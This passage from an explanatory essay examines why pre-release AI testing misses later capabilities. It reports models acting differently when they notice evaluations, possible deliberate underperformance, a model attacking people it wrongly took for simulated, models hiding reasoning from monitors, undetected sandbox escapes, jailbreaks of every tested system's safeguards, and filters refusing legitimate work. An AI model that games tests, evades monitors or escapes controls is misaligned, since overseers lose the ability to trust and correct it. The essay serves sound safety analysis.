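Threat analysis, random sampling and prediction from general competence all rely on results from before release, which describe the model with the tools, computing time and users it had during testing. After release, people add tools, give the model longer runs and try requests that no tester thought of. The model may also have behaved differently during testing because it noticed the tests. Developers allow for these differences in several ways when they decide whether to release a model.

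### Additions to a finished model

Suppose a company connects a released model with 1,000 skills to new software that gives it 50 more. The number of five-skill combinations rises from 8.25 trillion to about 10.5 trillion, and no tester could have tried the extra 2.3 trillion before release. Even one new skill adds 41 billion. Letting the model run longer can matter more. If it can then finish tasks that need six skills instead of five, the number of combinations it can reach grows about 166-fold.

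Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early estimate of such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed ways to improve a model after its main training, such as web browsing, better prompts and scaffolding, which is software that organises a model's work into steps. For each improvement, they estimated how much more training compute would have raised the model's score by the same amount. For most it was more than five times as much, and for some it was more than 20 times. Any extra training usually cost less than 1% of the original training, so many people besides the developer could afford it. However, the figures come from particular benchmarks, and an improvement may not help with other tasks. Web browsing, for example, may help a model answer questions about the news without improving its algebra.

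Later measurements also show large gains from letting models use more tokens and from improving scaffolding, the software that supports a model. Better scaffolding improved GPT-4 Turbo's hacking, for example. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, scaffolding is still a key factor in progress, and search and code execution make AI agents more useful for parts of biological design.

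Testers can measure some of these gains before release by using good tools and high token limits. They can't test with tools that nobody has built yet, and they may leave out runs that seem too expensive for an attacker. If the price of computing then falls tenfold, an attacker can make ten attempts for what one used to cost. Barnett and Thiergart think future models' abilities may be easier to draw out, because developers may train the models directly for agent work and the models may depend less on special software. That would narrow the gap between tested and later performance, but they consider the prediction very uncertain.

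### What users discover

Suppose testers run 100,000 tests before release, and users then send the model 100 million requests a day. Users will have sent more requests than the testers did in under a minute and a half. If every request needed ten skills and no two requests shared a set of five, users would cover all 8.25 trillion five-skill combinations in about 11 months. Real requests often repeat popular combinations, so covering the rare ones would take far longer, but users will still reach many combinations that the testers missed.

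Public use after release is a poor substitute for testing because nobody checks most of the model's answers. Users tend to notice and report obvious faults, as they did within days when GPT-4o began to flatter them. But someone who searches for a hazardous combination and finds one has strong reason to keep it secret.

Users may also find easier ways to do a task than the testers did. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that correctly answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test. It will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but real tasks don't come from that set, and a model may perform much better when people can approach a problem however they like.

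### When a model notices a test

Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model chooses to behave as its developer intends. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered the possibility that it was in such an evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it.

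Other evidence suggests that recent models sometimes do act on it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) describes a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

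Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for the same effect in Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the model's audit transcripts, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimates how this awareness changed the choices. Readers therefore can't tell whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

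These findings concern what models choose to do, so they don't show that any capability score is wrong. A model that passes a test without cheating has the skill, even if it recognized the test, but a model that fails may have failed on purpose. Given the 96% figure, testers can't rule out deliberate failure by assuming that Mythos 5.2 didn't notice the test, though the figure isn't evidence that it failed deliberately.

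Testers can train a model on worked solutions to draw out abilities it might be hiding. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work for known types of software flaw. It can't work for attacks no human has invented, since there are no solutions to train on. Testers can also compare a model's score with the one they would expect from its general competence. If a model leads on nearly every benchmark but does badly on one dangerous subject, testers should look for a reason. A model that held back only slightly, or only on a few combinations, would probably pass this check.

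Models can also mistake reality for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the incident in which a model under evaluation at AISI tried to attack real people. In simulated repeats, Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

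### Safety margins

The safety margins below dangerous thresholds can also allow for improvements after testing. Suppose a model that scores 70 on the museum's corrosion exam could help the forger, and better tools might add 15 points before the next exam. The museum should then strengthen its checks once a model scores 55.

The margin has to cover any improvement that could happen between one test and the next, which can be large. Suppose a developer sets a threshold at cyber tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. In AISI's study of computing time, the strongest models could reliably do tasks of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, which looks like a fivefold margin. With 50 million tokens, the same models could do 14-hour tasks, which is already past the threshold.

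The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to include a safety margin when they decide how much risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, for tests that failed to draw out a model's full ability, and for safeguards that people get around. The code lets the companies decide how large the margin should be.

Early versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies explicitly discussed such margins, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that OpenAI's policy depended on them implicitly. All three policies rely on an easier "precursor" ability appearing before the dangerous one and giving a warning. Barnett and Thiergart doubt this. The dangerous ability might follow before the next round of tests, or the same improvement might produce both abilities at once. A better way of eliciting a model's abilities could do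 this without any new training.

It can also be hard to tell how close a model is to a threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an exercise from Anthropic's biological risk tests in which teams used Mythos 5.2 for demanding research tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report with any model so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model is below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but wants to know what result would have put it above. He is not convinced that the method will show in advance that a model is about to cross the threshold.

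### Staged access and open weights

Developers can also limit who can explore a model's combinations, as Anthropic does by restricting Mythos to approved users. Because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than its predecessors, the company also set that model's cybersecurity filters to block some harmless and borderline requests. This second kind of safety margin means that the filters sometimes refuse ordinary customers' legitimate work.

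Staged access lets a developer learn from a small group of users before admitting a larger one. If someone finds a hazardous combination, the developer can tighten the filters or withdraw access, as long as the model runs only on computers the developer controls.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it afterward. Its developer can't update the safeguards on existing copies or see how people use them. Users can also train the model further and improve it on many combinations at once, as Zhao and colleagues did. The safety margin for a hosted model has to last until the next test, while the margin for an open-weight model has to cover every improvement that anyone will make for as long as copies exist.

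A closed model would be in the same position if its weights were stolen. Testers may have an advantage over attackers because they can use versions without safety training and train the model themselves. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers lose this advantage if attackers obtain the weights. A developer whose case for release depends on the advantage therefore also has to show that its security can protect the weights.

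### Monitoring, incident reports and repeated tests

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes three parts of oversight: auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Monitoring partly avoids the counting problem because a monitor examines the combinations that people use, so nobody has to list them beforehand. The monitor still has to recognise a hazardous combination when one occurs.

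The monitor is often another AI model, which reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at AISI report that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For example, models need to write down less of their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra wrote out no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes.

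In another experiment, AISI asked models to escape a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor checked only their actions. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped undetected 45% of the time, or in about 16% of all runs. Earlier models succeeded in less than 15% of their attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. But a release decision based on last year's detection rates would now be too optimistic.

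Incident reports can alert other developers to similar problems, as OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in did for Anthropic. Under the EU code, a company must submit an initial report of a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. Normally, it must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months.

Testing a model again after release lets evaluators try it with tools that did not exist before. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading systems before and after deployment, according to the British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Its access before release is less certain. Anthropic reportedly left the institute out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A later test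 can still find a hazard, but by then the public may have been using the model for weeks.

### Two kinds of safety case

A developer can bring all this evidence together in a written safety case. According to Barnett and Thiergart, safety cases based on a model's inability to do something dangerous often depend on the assumptions that a model that fails a test for an ability probably can't use that ability to cause harm, and that precursor abilities will appear before dangerous ones. Improvements after release could make either assumption false. In a safeguards case, the developer accepts that the model may have the ability and argues that filters, monitoring and security will keep anyone from using it to cause serious harm.

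OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for sufficient safeguards before the company releases a model that reaches the "High" threshold. It calls for sufficient safeguards during development if a model reaches the more dangerous "Critical" threshold.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report uses both inability and safeguard arguments about misaligned models. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model turned out to be misaligned. Anthropic considers severe misalignment that is both pervasive and undetected "very unlikely", but thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would deal with the resulting harm. It also acknowledges that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that capabilities may change suddenly with scale, and that models may notice tests more often than it thinks.

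A safeguards case needs evidence that the safeguards hold. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government summary from December 2025, reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The testers could still get past every system's safeguards. These results support the claim that safeguards slow attackers down, but not that they stop all of them.

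Testing a safeguard such as a filter involves even more cases than testing the model, because the filter has to work for every hazardous combination and every way of wording the request. A developer can tolerate some failures if it notices them quickly and can repair the filter before serious harm occurs, but it can't do either of these things for an open-weight model.

### How much evidence a release should need

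In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that nobody can reduce the risks of AI "to precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them very small. He proposes legislation based on five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
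- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release, or the training or internal use of a model, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, for instance through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one.
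- Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. The last principle could make safety margins last longer. If time horizons grew at half the current pace, a fourfold margin would last more than 14 months instead of about seven, giving testers more time to find what they had missed.

Under Amodei's scheme, some combinations remain untested, and regulators judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But even very small risks add up across releases. If each release had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, independent of the others, and the industry released 20 such models a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 10%.

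Barnett and Thiergart want a higher standard of evidence. They write that evaluations "should not be mistaken for guarantees of safety" and shouldn't be the main way of ensuring it. They think a test can show the latest point at which a developer must act, but that acting only then may be too late. Even a proof of safety before release could come too late, because a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe during training or internal use. Amodei's proposal partly meets this objection because it covers training and internal use as well as release.

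Neither black-box testing nor current verification tools can prove that no hazardous combination exists for a strong model. Regulators who demanded such proof would in effect stop the release of the most capable models until researchers found some other kind of evidence. Amodei considers stopping or pausing development both infeasible and undesirable. He cites the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

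Much of the disagreement is about what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive, as the combinatorial argument suggests it usually will be. Amodei's proposals would let a release go ahead unless someone finds an unacceptable risk, while a standard of proof would delay it until the developer shows that there is none. Allowing release by default is much easier to defend for harms that people can notice and repair, such as a model flattering its users, than for a pandemic, where the first failure could kill millions before anyone corrected it.

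Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, said in September 2026 that testing is "good but clearly insufficient" and that countries have to build up their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). The museum could do the same by improving its laboratory checks. Better checks would catch a fake bronze whichever AI model had helped to make it, including an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.
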